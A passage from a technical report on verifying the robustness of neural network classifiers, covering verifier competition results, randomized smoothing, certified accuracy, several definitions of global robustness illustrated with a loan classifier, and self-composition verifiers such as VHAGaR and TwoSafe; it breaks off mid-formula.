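Running fast methods first saves time and sometimes certifies more inputs. Maleki and Adibi tested two incomplete verifiers on handwritten digits. The fast one certified 14% of the digits. The slow one, which computes tighter bounds, certified 22% in 156 minutes. When they ran the fast one first and used the slow one only on the remaining digits, they certified 36% in 72 minutes. The slow verifier's calculation never converged on some digits, so it missed some that the fast one certified, although in theory it should have certified them all.

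In that example, the true share of robust digits was between 36% and 48%. In general, proofs give the lower limit and successful attacks give the upper one. Reporting both limits is more honest than reporting the lower one as if it were the true share.

De Palma and Urban show a problem with counting a verifier's "unknown" results as failures. They use a verifier to find the pixels that an image's label depends on. A pixel is irrelevant if the verifier can prove that changing it, together with the other irrelevant pixels, never alters the label. The standard method treats all other pixels as relevant, including those on which the verifier ran out of time. For one handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 ReLUs, these "relevant" pixels covered a large part of the image, so they explained very little about the label. De Palma and Urban instead kept the unknown pixels in a separate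 group and let them vary in later checks. The pixels with actual counterexamples then covered only a small area and corresponded to a recognisable change from one digit to another.

### How good verifiers are now

The main track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 3,373 problems. Many are about local robustness, while others concern topics such as aircraft control or power grids. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor, solved 3,164 problems (94%). SuperSimple solved 1,551 (46%).

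SuperSimple fell behind the winner mostly on proofs. It produced 544 to the winner's 1,982, but found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182. Simple tools can therefore be quite effective at finding faults, but proving robustness usually requires a more sophisticated verifier. Such verifiers have become easier to write. Vibecheck, which a team of two built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 problems solved and no incorrect results.

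The number of parameters in a classifier poorly predicts how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these allowed only a single pixel to change. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it solved 123 of 200 problems. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The scores don't establish whether ACT was better or wrong, because the benchmark's designers had removed most images with counterexamples, so a program that always answered "robust" could also score very well.

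Problems with known answers are the remedy. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, built 225 problems in which the network is robust by construction. One of their designs uses pairs of neurons that compute ReLU(s + b) and ReLU(s + c), with b greater than c. The first is never smaller than the second, so their difference can never be negative. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately misses this, just as interval arithmetic missed the shared x₂ above. With ten minutes per problem, the five verifiers proved these numbers of problems:

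| Verifier | Problems proved, out of 225 |
| --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 |
| PyRAT | 160 |
| Marabou | 122 |
| nnenum | 105 |

Some totals are low because the tool does not support certain network types. More worryingly, several verifiers reported that robust networks were not robust. Most of these errors came from numerical tolerances and appeared, for example, when Troxell and colleagues set ε to 99.9% of the exact distance to the nearest counterexample. In a separate test on networks that were not robust, one popular verifier wrongly reported a proof of robustness because of a bug, which its developers have since fixed. A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because it looks the same as a true proof, whereas anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it.

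Because computers round numbers, two programs can compute slightly different outputs from the same network and input, which can also make it unclear whether a counterexample is real. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the input limits, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the limits exactly. If the network's output met the conditions for a counterexample only to within 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result did not count against a tool that had proved the property.

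When judging a certificate, it therefore helps to know which verifier and version produced it and how close the result was to the limit. Checking the result with a second verifier that works differently is a safeguard that takes little effort.

### A fault detector for satellites

Robustness checks can give complete answers for small networks in real products. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that looks for signs of failure in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite. Nobody can repair a wheel in orbit, so early warnings matter. The program distinguishes four kinds of anomaly, each with three levels of urgency.

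The method first estimates friction from measurements of the wheel's speed and torque, and summarises the changes in friction as two histograms. Two neural networks then use the histograms to detect two of the anomalies. Each network has a single hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, which is small enough for the verifier Marabou to always reach a definite answer. The team gives Marabou an interval for every bar of a histogram to check whether the network's predicted class stays the same for all values in those intervals.

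The satellite's sensors produce measurements, which the first stage of the program turns into histograms. The engineers care about noise, missing data and slow drift in the measurements, and these disturbances change the histograms. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the first stage, because its designers had not built it with verification in mind. A proof about a network therefore covers a disturbance only if the resulting histogram stays within the chosen intervals. The team says that its method increases confidence in the whole algorithm but does not prove the algorithm robust.

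### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound needs the network's weights and becomes slow on hard problems. Randomized smoothing avoids both difficulties by changing the classifier. The smoothed classifier runs the original classifier on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label.

Suppose the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives a noisy copy of x its most common label with probability p. If p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every input within this L2 distance of x:

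r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal random number falls with probability p.

The loan classifier, with its threshold of 0.50, shows where the formula comes from. Suppose an applicant is at 0.60 and σ is 0.10. A noisy copy falls below 0.50 only if the noise lowers it by more than one standard deviation, so the classifier approves about 84% of copies. Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1, which gives a radius of 0.10, the distance from 0.60 to the threshold. Other classifiers may have boundaries of any shape, but for a given p, no shape makes the majority disappear sooner than a single straight boundary does as the input moves. The formula is therefore safe for every classifier, however large, and applying it requires only running the classifier.

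In practice nobody knows p exactly. If the bank tries 1,000 noisy copies and the classifier approves 841, the bank can conclude that p is at least about 0.80, with a 0.1% chance that this method gives too high a figure. The certified radius then shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.08. The 0.1% chance of error applies to each certificate separately, so on average up to ten of 10,000 certificates may be wrong.

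The certificate also doesn't cover the original classifier. Suppose a fault makes the bank's program reject everyone between 0.595 and 0.605. This affects only about 4% of the noisy copies of 0.60, so the smoothed classifier still approves that applicant and everyone nearby, even though the original program rejects that applicant. A bank that certifies the smoothed version must therefore also use it for decisions, which means running the program many times for each applicant and accepting a small chance that the sampled majority is wrong.

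Most VNN-COMP certificates use L∞, so comparing them with these L2 certificates requires care. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by the same amount, the L2 distance is about 55 times the L∞ distance. An L2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to about 2.3/255.

### Certified accuracy

Researchers usually summarise many local checks by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

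Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks that represent the state of the art in training for certification. α,β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Images and L∞ tolerance | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
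| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this table is 66.04% at a tolerance of 2/255, but only 35.49% at the more common 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' model scored 73.71% under attack at 8/255, which is an upper limit on its robust accuracy because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. The 35.49% is a lower limit for a different model, so the two numbers are consistent but not interchangeable.

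The last column matters when comparing the first two rows. The verifier proved robustness for 66.04% of images with the standard network and 60.28% with the wide one. If every image that timed out were in fact robust, those figures would rise to 72.62% and 74.61%, so the table does not settle which network is more robust.

### From test inputs to new ones

Each proof behind a certified accuracy of 66% covers one test image and its neighbourhood. A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of these neighbourhoods, so the proofs do not establish that the classifier is robust around it, or even labels it correctly. Statistical methods can estimate how often the classifier would be both correct and robust on new inputs of the same kind, but they cannot determine whether it is for any particular input.

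An input can be locally robust while others in its neighbourhood are not, as with the loan applicants at 0.58 and 0.53. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beyond Robustness* that the measured share can therefore depend heavily on which inputs are in the test set. They draw two similar test sets on which the same decision tree scores 0.7 and 0.4.

The loan classifier can produce the same effect. With ε = 0.05, it is locally robust below 0.45 and from 0.55 upwards. If all its decisions are correct, five test applicants at 0.20, 0.44, 0.56, 0.70 and 0.90 all pass, so the certified accuracy is 100%. If the second and third applicants were each 0.02 closer to the threshold, at 0.46 and 0.54, both would fail and the same classifier's certified accuracy would be 60%.

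Calzavara and colleagues propose a stricter measure called resilience. (They use "stable" for what this report calls locally robust, and "robust" for inputs that are also correctly labelled.) A classifier is resilient at a test input if it labels the input correctly and is locally robust both there and at every other input in a surrounding region. The region represents other inputs that could have been in the test set instead. If it extends 0.02 in each direction, the applicants at 0.44 and 0.56 no longer pass, because their regions reach into the part of the scale where local robustness fails. Both test sets now score 60%. In Calzavara and colleagues' own example, the two test sets both score 40%.

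In the loan example, resilience is the same as local robustness with a tolerance of 0.07, the sum of the two distances. This equivalence holds whenever both distances use the same norm and the surrounding region is no wider than ε, so an ordinary local verifier can check resilience in those cases. Calzavara and colleagues allow more general attacks, such as those in which changing each feature has a cost and the attacker has a budget. For these attacks, they analyse the decision tree itself, without test data.

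One program for checking decision trees follows two groups of inputs down the tree: those that reach a leaf unchanged, and those that reach it only after an attacker has pushed them across a threshold. It marks inputs as possibly unstable if they reach one leaf unchanged and a leaf with a different label after an attack. The program may mark some stable inputs, but it misses no unstable ones, so local robustness is certain for every unmarked input. A test input counts as resilient if it passes the ordinary check and its surrounding region contains no marked inputs. The resulting score is a lower bound on the true resilience.

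Resilience makes the score less dependent on luck, but resilience still covers only the regions around the test inputs. In the loan example, an applicant at 0.50 is outside all five regions under either test set. The bank would have to check that applicant separately to learn that its decision there is not locally robust.

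## Stating a global property that a useful classifier can meet

The loan classifier fails plain global robustness, and moving its threshold does not help. The problem is the definition, which a classifier on most input spaces can meet only by giving every input the same label. Researchers have therefore proposed weaker definitions that exempt some inputs or compare something other than labels.

### Why the plain definition forces a single label

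Suppose a chain of inputs leads from a to b, and each input in the chain is at most ε from the next:

a = x₀, x₁, x₂, …, xₖ = b

Every two consecutive inputs form a close pair, so plain global robustness requires them to have the same label. All the inputs from x₀ to xₖ therefore have the same label, and so do a and b. If a chain like this joins every two inputs, the classifier gives the whole input space one label.

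In the loan example, 20 steps of 0.05 lead from 0 to 1, and a smaller ε only makes the chain longer. Similarly, with an L∞ tolerance of 8/255, each step can move every pixel value in an image eight brightness levels towards its target, so at most 32 steps turn any image into any other of the same size. Most images along the way are meaningless blends, but the plain definition covers those too.

The argument fails if the inputs form groups that are more than ε apart, since no chain can cross the gap. Categorical features create such groups. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants have a job, and never treats someone with a job as similar to someone without one. It could then approve everyone who has a job, reject everyone else and meet the plain definition, but within each group the applicant's number could not affect the decision. Athavale and colleagues raised this objection in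 2024 against two fairness verifiers that divide the input space by category.

In Yang and colleagues' measurements, images of different classes were much more than ε apart, which suggests that real photographs may also form separate groups. If so, a classifier that only had to be robust on real photographs could meet the plain definition and still be accurate. But that set of inputs is hard to define. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that a formal description of the meaningful inputs generally does not exist.

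The chain argument is also much weaker for scores. If the scores of two close inputs may differ by up to δ, the scores at the two ends of a chain of k steps may differ by up to kδ. A loan score can therefore rise from 0 to 1 over 20 steps if δ is at least 0.05.

### Five weaker definitions

To compare the definitions, suppose the bank's program computes a probability of approval, p(x) = σ(40(x − 0.5)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It approves an applicant if p(x) is at least 0.5, so its decisions are the same as before. Its confidence, conf(x), is the probability of the label it chooses. The confidence is 0.50 at the threshold, 0.73 at 0.025 away from it, 0.88 at 0.05 and 0.98 at 0.10.

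| Definition | Requirement | When the loan classifier meets it, with ε = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention | Two close inputs get the same label, unless the classifier abstains on at least one of them | If it abstains from 0.475 up to, but not including, 0.525 |
| One-sided confidence | If conf(x) > κ, every input close to x gets the same label as x | For κ of about 0.88 or more |
| Two-sided confidence | If two close inputs both have confidence above κ, they get the same label | For κ of about 0.73 or more |
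| Score limit | For every label, the scores of two close inputs differ by less than δ | For δ above about 0.46 |
| Generated inputs | With probability at least 1 − δ, a random input from a generative model and all its variants get the correct label | Depends on the generative model |

### Allowing the classifier to abstain

*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) adds an extra output, ⊥, for when the classifier declines to give a label. Its definition of global robustness requires any two close inputs to get the same label unless at least one of them gets ⊥. The classifier therefore has to abstain in a strip between any two regions with different labels. In the loan example, every rejected applicant is then below 0.475 and every approved one is at 0.525 or above, so a rejected applicant and an approved one are always more than 0.05 apart.

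Leino and colleagues also show how to build such a classifier from an ordinary network. The network computes a score for each label and chooses the label j with the highest score. For each label i, let yᵢ be its score and Kᵢ an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of that score, so that moving the input by a distance r changes the score by at most Kᵢr. The new output gets the score

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)r)

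The classifier abstains unless yⱼ is greater than y_⊥. If it answers, the original network is locally robust at that input with tolerance r (Theorem 1 of the paper). Within distance r of the input, the winning score yⱼ can fall by at most Kⱼr and any other score yᵢ can rise by at most Kᵢr, so yⱼ remains the highest.

Theorem 2 turns the local guarantee into a global one by setting r to ε/2. Suppose the new classifier gives labels to two inputs that are at most ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. By Theorem 1, the original network gives the midpoint the same label as each input, so the two inputs have the same label.

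For the loan classifier, let the scores be 20(x − 0.5) for "approve" and −20(x − 0.5) for "reject", which produce the probability p(x) given above. Both Lipschitz constants are 20 and r is 0.025, so the winning score must lead by more than (20 + 20) × 0.025 = 1. It does so only when x is more than 0.025 from the threshold. The construction therefore abstains on the strip in the table and also at 0.525.

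The two-neuron network also needs a strip. Its output changes by at most twice the L∞ distance between two inputs, so K is 2. With ε = 0.05, the network has to abstain whenever its output is within Kε/2 = 0.05 of the threshold, from 0.80 to 0.90. The attack in the previous section moved an input with output 0.94 to one with output 0.84, changing the classification from "yes" to "no". With the strip, the network still classifies the first input as "yes" but abstains on the second, so the pair no longer counts as a violation.

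For larger networks, Leino and colleagues bound K by multiplying the largest factors by which the individual layers can stretch a distance. The product can be too high, because the inputs that one layer stretches most may not be the ones that the next layer stretches most. For the two-neuron network, the product is 2 in L2 distance, which is exact. In L∞ distance it is 4, twice the true value, and the strip of abstentions would be twice as wide as necessary. Leino and colleagues also found the L∞ bound loose and worked with L2. The margin argument holds for other norms too, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states it for general p-norms.

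The cost of a loose bound here is that the classifier abstains on inputs where the original network is in fact robust.

### What abstention costs

A classifier that abstains on every input is globally robust under this definition, so a claim of global robustness means little without the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Leino and colleagues discourage abstention during training by counting every abstention as a wrong answer, so the network learns to separate the labels by a wide margin where the training examples are.

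In ordinary networks, a global Lipschitz constant is far too large to certify anything useful, because it has to cover the steepest place in the whole input space. Leino and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs that local Lipschitz constants are enough to certify, there is another classifier whose global constant certifies the whole set. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest member of the set, with a score that grows in proportion to the input's distance from the decision boundary. The global constant works here because the score is equally steep everywhere.

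That proof doesn't guarantee that training will find such a classifier, but the experiments were encouraging. The experiments used L2 distance, and the last column gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly without abstaining.

| Images | r | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy under a PGD attack | Correct and certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 97.8% | 95.7% |
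| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 36/255 | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |

By Theorem 2, each of these networks is globally robust with a tolerance of 2r if it is allowed to abstain. On CIFAR-10, abstention lowers the share of correct answers by 18.6 percentage points. Part of this loss comes from a loose bound on the global Lipschitz constant, which was 15.8, while the steepest slope a search found was 11.0. Leino and colleagues estimate that using the lower figure would raise the certified share from 58% to 64%, though this would not give a valid proof.

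The tolerance on CIFAR-10 is also small. Even a change of size 2r, spread equally over the 3,072 numbers in an image, alters each by only about 1.3 of 255 brightness levels. But certification takes almost no extra time, because the Lipschitz bound stays the same after training. Certifying all 10,000 test images took under half a second, compared with over ten hours for randomized smoothing.

Networks of this kind have since become much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes an architecture whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. At an L2 tolerance of 1, versions with one to two billion parameters improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz-based models.

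The definition has another weakness, which better training can't remove. The loan classifier with abstention rejects an applicant at 0.474 but abstains on one at 0.476. If the bank sends abstentions to a loan officer, only the second applicant gets another chance. The definition allows such pairs by design, because if it treated ⊥ as one more label, the chain argument would apply again and force a single output everywhere.

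### Requiring one input to be confident

A global property can also be defined with a confidence threshold, which needs no extra output. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues proposed that every input with a softmax confidence above κ must have the same label as all inputs within ε of it. The property is one-sided because the neighbours can have any confidence. If it holds, a confidence above κ is enough to show that the classifier is locally robust at that input.

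The lowest κ for the loan classifier is the confidence of its most confident decision that has a close neighbour with the other label. That decision is the rejection at 0.45, which is exactly 0.05 from the approval at 0.50. Its confidence is σ(2), or about 0.88, so the property holds for κ from that value upwards. At this lowest κ, the property exempts applicants from 0.45 to 0.55, a tenth of the input range.

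Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen use the same idea but measure confidence as the gap between the highest score and the next highest. They look for the smallest gap that guarantees a label will not change, which they call the "minimal globally robust bound". For the loan scores above, this bound is about 2, which exempts the same applicants as a softmax confidence of 0.88.

They define the bound separately for each label, and the changes to an image need not be limited by a norm. In one example, they put a black 3 × 3 square in the centre of a handwritten digit and ask how large the gap must be to ensure that no image classified as a 2 is then classified as a 3. A designer can also allow some mistakes and forbid others, such as allowing an altered image of a dog to be classified as a cat but not as a truck.

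### Requiring both inputs to be confident

The one-sided property forbids some label changes that may be harmless. In 2026, Athavale and colleagues gave the example of a network that labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence, but labels a slightly altered copy "cat" with 60% confidence. With κ at 80%, this violates the one-sided property. Yet a user who rejects every answer below 80% would never act on the "cat" label. Their two-sided version therefore forbids only pairs in which both inputs have confidence above κ and the labels differ.

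In the loan example, the worst case is now a pair on opposite sides of the threshold and equally far from it, at 0.475 and just under 0.525. Both decisions have a confidence of about σ(1), or 0.73, which is the lowest κ for which the property holds. Any classifier that meets the one-sided property also meets the two-sided one at the same κ. The converse is false, because the loan classifier at κ = 0.80 meets the two-sided property but not the one-sided one.

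If a classifier abstains whenever its confidence is κ or less, it gives two inputs different labels only if its confidence on both is above κ. The two-sided property therefore holds exactly when this abstaining classifier is globally robust in Leino and colleagues' sense. With κ at 0.73, the loan classifier would abstain on almost the same strip as before.

The usefulness of the two-sided property depends on whether the bank acts on low-confidence decisions. The bank approves an applicant at 0.53 with confidence 0.77 and rejects one at 0.49 with confidence 0.60, which the property allows when κ is 0.73. If the bank acts on every decision regardless of confidence, the two applicants still get different answers, and someone who can slightly lower an applicant's number can turn an approval into a rejection. The one-sided property at the same κ would count the pair as a violation.

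The difference also matters for real networks. Athavale and colleagues tested a network that recognises a person's activity from 561 sensor features. With ε = 0.01, their verifier proved the two-sided property at κ = 0.9 and found a counterexample at κ = 0.6. It timed out on the one-sided property at κ = 0.9.

### Can a network be confidently wrong?

These properties only forbid disagreement between neighbours when one or both are confident. They do not promise correct answers, so the fact that neural networks can be very confident in wrong answers is not a decisive objection to basing the properties on confidence. A bank that reversed all its decisions but kept the same confidences would meet both properties for almost exactly the same values of κ.

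Excessive confidence makes the properties harder to meet. Suppose the loan score were σ(400(x − 0.5)), which gives the same decisions but rises ten times as steeply. The one-sided property would then require κ to be about 0.999999998, and the two-sided one would require about 0.99995. A confident mistake next to a confident correct answer violates both properties.

In 2024, Athavale and colleagues tested a network trained on COMPAS data, which concern criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They used a fairness version of the one-sided property, which compares otherwise similar people of different ethnicities. Their verifier found a pair that violated the property, in which the network's confidence for one person was 0.969. It could prove the property only for confidence above 0.999, a level that few decisions may reach.

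Low confidence is the more serious problem. A network whose confidence never exceeds κ meets both properties without any restriction on its labels. With a loan score of σ(4(x − 0.5)), the bank would again make the same decisions, but its confidence would never exceed 0.88, so both properties would hold trivially at κ = 0.9. The lowest κ for the one-sided property would fall from 0.88 to 0.55, which looks like a stronger guarantee but exempts exactly the same applicants. Values of κ can therefore be compared between networks only if each is reported with the share of inputs whose confidence exceeds it.

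Athavale and colleagues replied in 2024 that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated, meaning its confidence does not match how often it is right, and that other research deals with calibration. Leaving calibration to that research is reasonable, but someone who relies on the certificate still needs to know whether it covers any inputs.

Their result for a network trained on German credit data shows why. They found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7, but report that at 0.75 the network is robust for all input distances, having tested distances up to 1.0. If a distance of 1.0 spans the full range of every feature, all inputs are within that distance of each other, so robustness would require them all to share the label of any input above the threshold. Since the counterexamples show that the network uses both labels, no input could then have a confidence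 above 0.75, and the proof would apply to no inputs.

The 2026 paper acknowledges this risk. Its verifier searched for inputs that reach the required confidence and found some for every network except one designed to prevent aircraft collisions. This check is useful, but a network that confidently gives every input the same label would pass it. Finding confident inputs with at least two different labels would rule out that case.

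### Limiting how fast scores change

Katz and colleagues avoid both thresholds and abstention by limiting how much the scores of close inputs may differ. The limit applies to every input in the chosen region, including those at a decision boundary. Researchers still build verifiers for a similar definition that uses two tolerances and a box-shaped region, for example in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

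In the loan example, the probability of approval changes fastest around the threshold, rising from 0.27 at 0.475 to 0.73 at 0.525. The classifier therefore meets the definition for any δ above about 0.46. This is a poor result for a probability, and it correctly reflects the problem, which is the steep part of the score. A score that rose from 0 to 1 as gradually as possible would need a δ of only about 0.05.

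Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that limiting how much scores change still allows labels to change. However, the limit protects any input whose highest score leads the others by at least 2δ. Moving to a close input can lower that score by less than δ and raise any other by less than δ, so the label stays the same. In the loan example, this requires a lead of about 0.92, or a confidence of 0.96. The direct calculation gave a lower confidence, 0.88, because the score changes more slowly away from the threshold.

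The scale of the scores also matters. Katz and colleagues use the network's raw output values, which have no fixed range. Dividing them all by 100 would leave every label unchanged but shrink every difference between scores a hundredfold, making any given δ easier to meet. A limit on raw scores therefore has to be set relative to something, such as the usual gap between the highest score and the next. Probabilities have a fixed range, but how quickly they change with the input still depends on how the network converts scores into probabilities.

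In 2017, Katz and colleagues considered their global definition too hard to check in practice, so they tried a local version on one of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. With an input tolerance of 0.018, three of five test points met a score limit of 0.01, four met 0.02 and all five met 0.03. Unlike a test of labels, this test gives a graded answer and works for inputs close to a boundary.

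### Covering only realistic inputs

The other definitions apply to every possible input, realistic or not. Fijalkow and Gupta (2019), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, use generative models to define which inputs matter. A generative model turns a list of random numbers, called noise, into an image. They train one for each label, so that one produces only threes and another only eights. A classifier is globally robust in their sense if, for each label c:

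P(every z′ within ε of z produces an image that the classifier labels c) ≥ 1 − δ

Here z is random noise, ε is a distance between noises instead of images, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. This definition requires labels to be correct as well as matching. It also avoids the chain argument. A chain of small steps can join any two noises, but every image from the generator of threes is supposed to be a three, so they should all get the same label.

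Suppose a generator for creditworthy applicants turns noise z into the number 0.70 + 0.10z, where z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A noise tolerance of 0.5 then corresponds to 0.05 on the bank's scale. The bank approves an applicant and all their variants if the applicant's number is at least 0.55, which has a probability of about 93%. If the generator centred its applicants on 0.60 instead, the probability would be 69% for the same classifier.

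Fijalkow and Gupta observed the same dependence on the generator. One of their digit classifiers was right on 99.79% of ordinary test images and 98.89% of images from a standard generator. When they trained the generator on digits that they had rotated, sheared and shifted, the classifier's accuracy on generated images fell to 92.82%. These figures measure accuracy without variation in the noise. Two generators trained on separate halves of a larger dataset gave nearly the same results, so the choice of training data seems to matter more than chance differences between generators.

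The definition also assumes that the generated images are realistic. Five people looked at 100 of them and correctly identified 96, so a classifier that failed on a few percent of the images might be failing only on unrealistic ones. The definition further assumes that similar noises produce similar images. Fijalkow and Gupta found that they usually do, but the definition sets no limit on how different two such images may be. It also never compares two nearly identical images if they come from distant noises or from the generators of two different labels.

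The probability is simple to estimate in principle, by drawing random noises and checking local robustness around each one. Fijalkow and Gupta calculate that 10,000 draws would give a precision of about one percentage point. But each check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes on a medium-sized network. At one minute per check, a single classifier would take about a week. They searched for counterexamples instead, and found them in less than a minute.

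## Proving or estimating global robustness

A verifier can try to prove that no pair of inputs in a region breaks a global property. Another approach samples inputs, checks local robustness at each one and estimates how often it fails. Proofs have so far been limited to networks with up to a few thousand neurons, and often cover only a small part of the input space. Sampling works for much larger networks, but it cannot rule out all failures, and its estimate applies only to inputs like those sampled.

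### Tying two copies together

The standard proof method is self-composition, in which the verifier runs two copies of the network on inputs x and y, with |x − y| ≤ ε, and bounds the difference between their outputs. The verifier has to track the difference between the two copies through every layer, as well as limiting the distance between the inputs.

The two-neuron network shows why. Its output is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.05. Suppose we want to prove that the outputs for two inputs within ε of each other never differ by more than 0.12.

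Bounding each copy separately does not work. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2] and the second ReLU's output lies in [0, 1], so each copy's output lies in [0, 3], and these bounds allow the two outputs to differ by as much as 3. Tighter bounds on each copy would hardly help, because the actual outputs range from 0 to 2, which still allows a difference of 2.

Multiplying the norms of the layers gives a much better factor of 4 in L∞ distance, but the resulting limit of 0.2 is still above 0.12.

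The exact answer comes from keeping the differences as symbols. Let d₁ and d₂ be the differences between the two copies' inputs, each between −0.05 and 0.05. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, the first ReLU passes on its difference, d₁ + d₂, unchanged. The second ReLU passes on some fraction a of its difference, d₁ − d₂. The fraction is 1 if the ReLU is active in both copies, 0 if it is active in neither, and somewhere from 0 to 1 if it is active in only one. The outputs therefore differ by

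(d₁ + d₂) + a(d₁ − d₂) = (1 + a)d₁ + (1 − a)d₂

The two coefficients are never negative and add up to 2, so the outputs differ by at most 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. The inputs (0.55, 0.20) and (0.50, 0.20) reach this maximum, with outputs of 1.1 and 1.0.

A real network has an unknown fraction like a for every unstable ReLU, and the fractions in one layer affect the differences that reach the next. Three recent verifiers deal with this differently. They also prove different properties, so the sizes of the networks they can handle are not directly comparable.

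| Verifier | Property | Inputs covered in the tests | Largest network tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VHAGaR (2024) | An image with a margin above some bound keeps its label under a given alteration | Every possible image of the right size | 2,077 neurons |
| TwoSafe (2026) | One-sided or two-sided confidence | A fixed range for each input, often the full range | 500 ReLU neurons |
| SABRE (2026) | Score limit for one output | Set ranges of aircraft data, or a small region around one image | 9,518 neurons |

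### VHAGaR: searching for the most confident failure

In *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen present VHAGaR, a verifier that computes the smallest confidence margin that guarantees an allowed alteration won't change an image's label. It does this by searching for the most confident image whose label such an alteration can still change.

1. VHAGaR writes both copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take any value and others only 0 or 1. Each ReLU has a 0-or-1 variable for whether it is active. The solving time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables, and the second copy doubles it.
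2. It adds known relations between the copies. If the alteration blackens one pixel, for example, any first-layer neuron that does not read this pixel has the same value in both copies. In a small example with six ReLUs, such relations remove three of the twelve 0-or-1 variables.
3. It attacks up to 10,000 images at once, changing both the images and their alterations to find confident images that still have counterexamples. The most confident one gives a lower limit on the answer.
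4. A solver then raises the lower limit by finding better counterexamples, and reduces the upper limit by ruling them out, until the two meet or time runs out.

In the loan example, where the margin is 40 times the distance from the threshold, the attack might find an applicant at 0.46, whom the bank rejects with a margin of 1.6, while it approves one at 0.50. If the solver has ruled out failures with margins above 2.4, the answer lies between 1.6 and 2.4. With more time, both limits would move to 2.

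Most of VHAGaR's speed comes from the relations between the copies. On two networks for handwritten digits, it took 1.7 times as long without the attack and 78.6 times as long with neither the attack nor the relations.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons. They ran a separate search of up to three hours for every pair of original and new labels. For comparison, they extended the verifier Marabou to search for the same bound. The average gap between the upper and lower limits on the bound was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.

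These gaps appear to be in units of the networks' raw scores. The highest margin any image could reach ranged from 3.3 to 147 depending on the network, so networks with large scores dominate the averages. Percentages of that highest margin are easier to interpret, and the table gives some of them, averaged over labels. Its last two columns describe the images in the dataset.

| Network and alteration | VHAGaR's limits | Marabou's limits | Highest margin with a counterexample found, dataset images | Highest margin of any dataset image |
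| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, 2,077 neurons, L∞ change of up to 0.05 | 25% to 25% | 0% to 304% | 12% | 42% |
| Digits, 550 neurons, L∞ change of up to 0.05 | 23% to 44% | 3% to 181% | 12% | 30% |
| Digits, 550 neurons, rotation by 10° | 80% to 81% | 33% to 155% | 11% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons, patch of up to 9 × 9 pixels | 51% to 62% | 1% to 313% | 8% | 43% |

No image can have a margin above 100%, so Marabou's upper limits in this table rule out nothing.

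The rotation result is almost exact but has little practical use, because it guarantees a label only if the margin is above 81% of the maximum, and no digit in the dataset has a margin above 30%. The images that make the bound so high are presumably not recognisable digits. The guarantee in the first row, by contrast, covers the most confident digits, which have margins between 25% and 42%.

### TwoSafe: describing close pairs exactly

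Athavale and colleagues built TwoSafe to prove the one-sided and two-sided confidence properties. Its main idea is a way of writing down all close pairs at once. For one input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, the formulas are:

x = 0.5 + 0.475e + 0.025a

y = 0.5 + 0.475e + 0.025b

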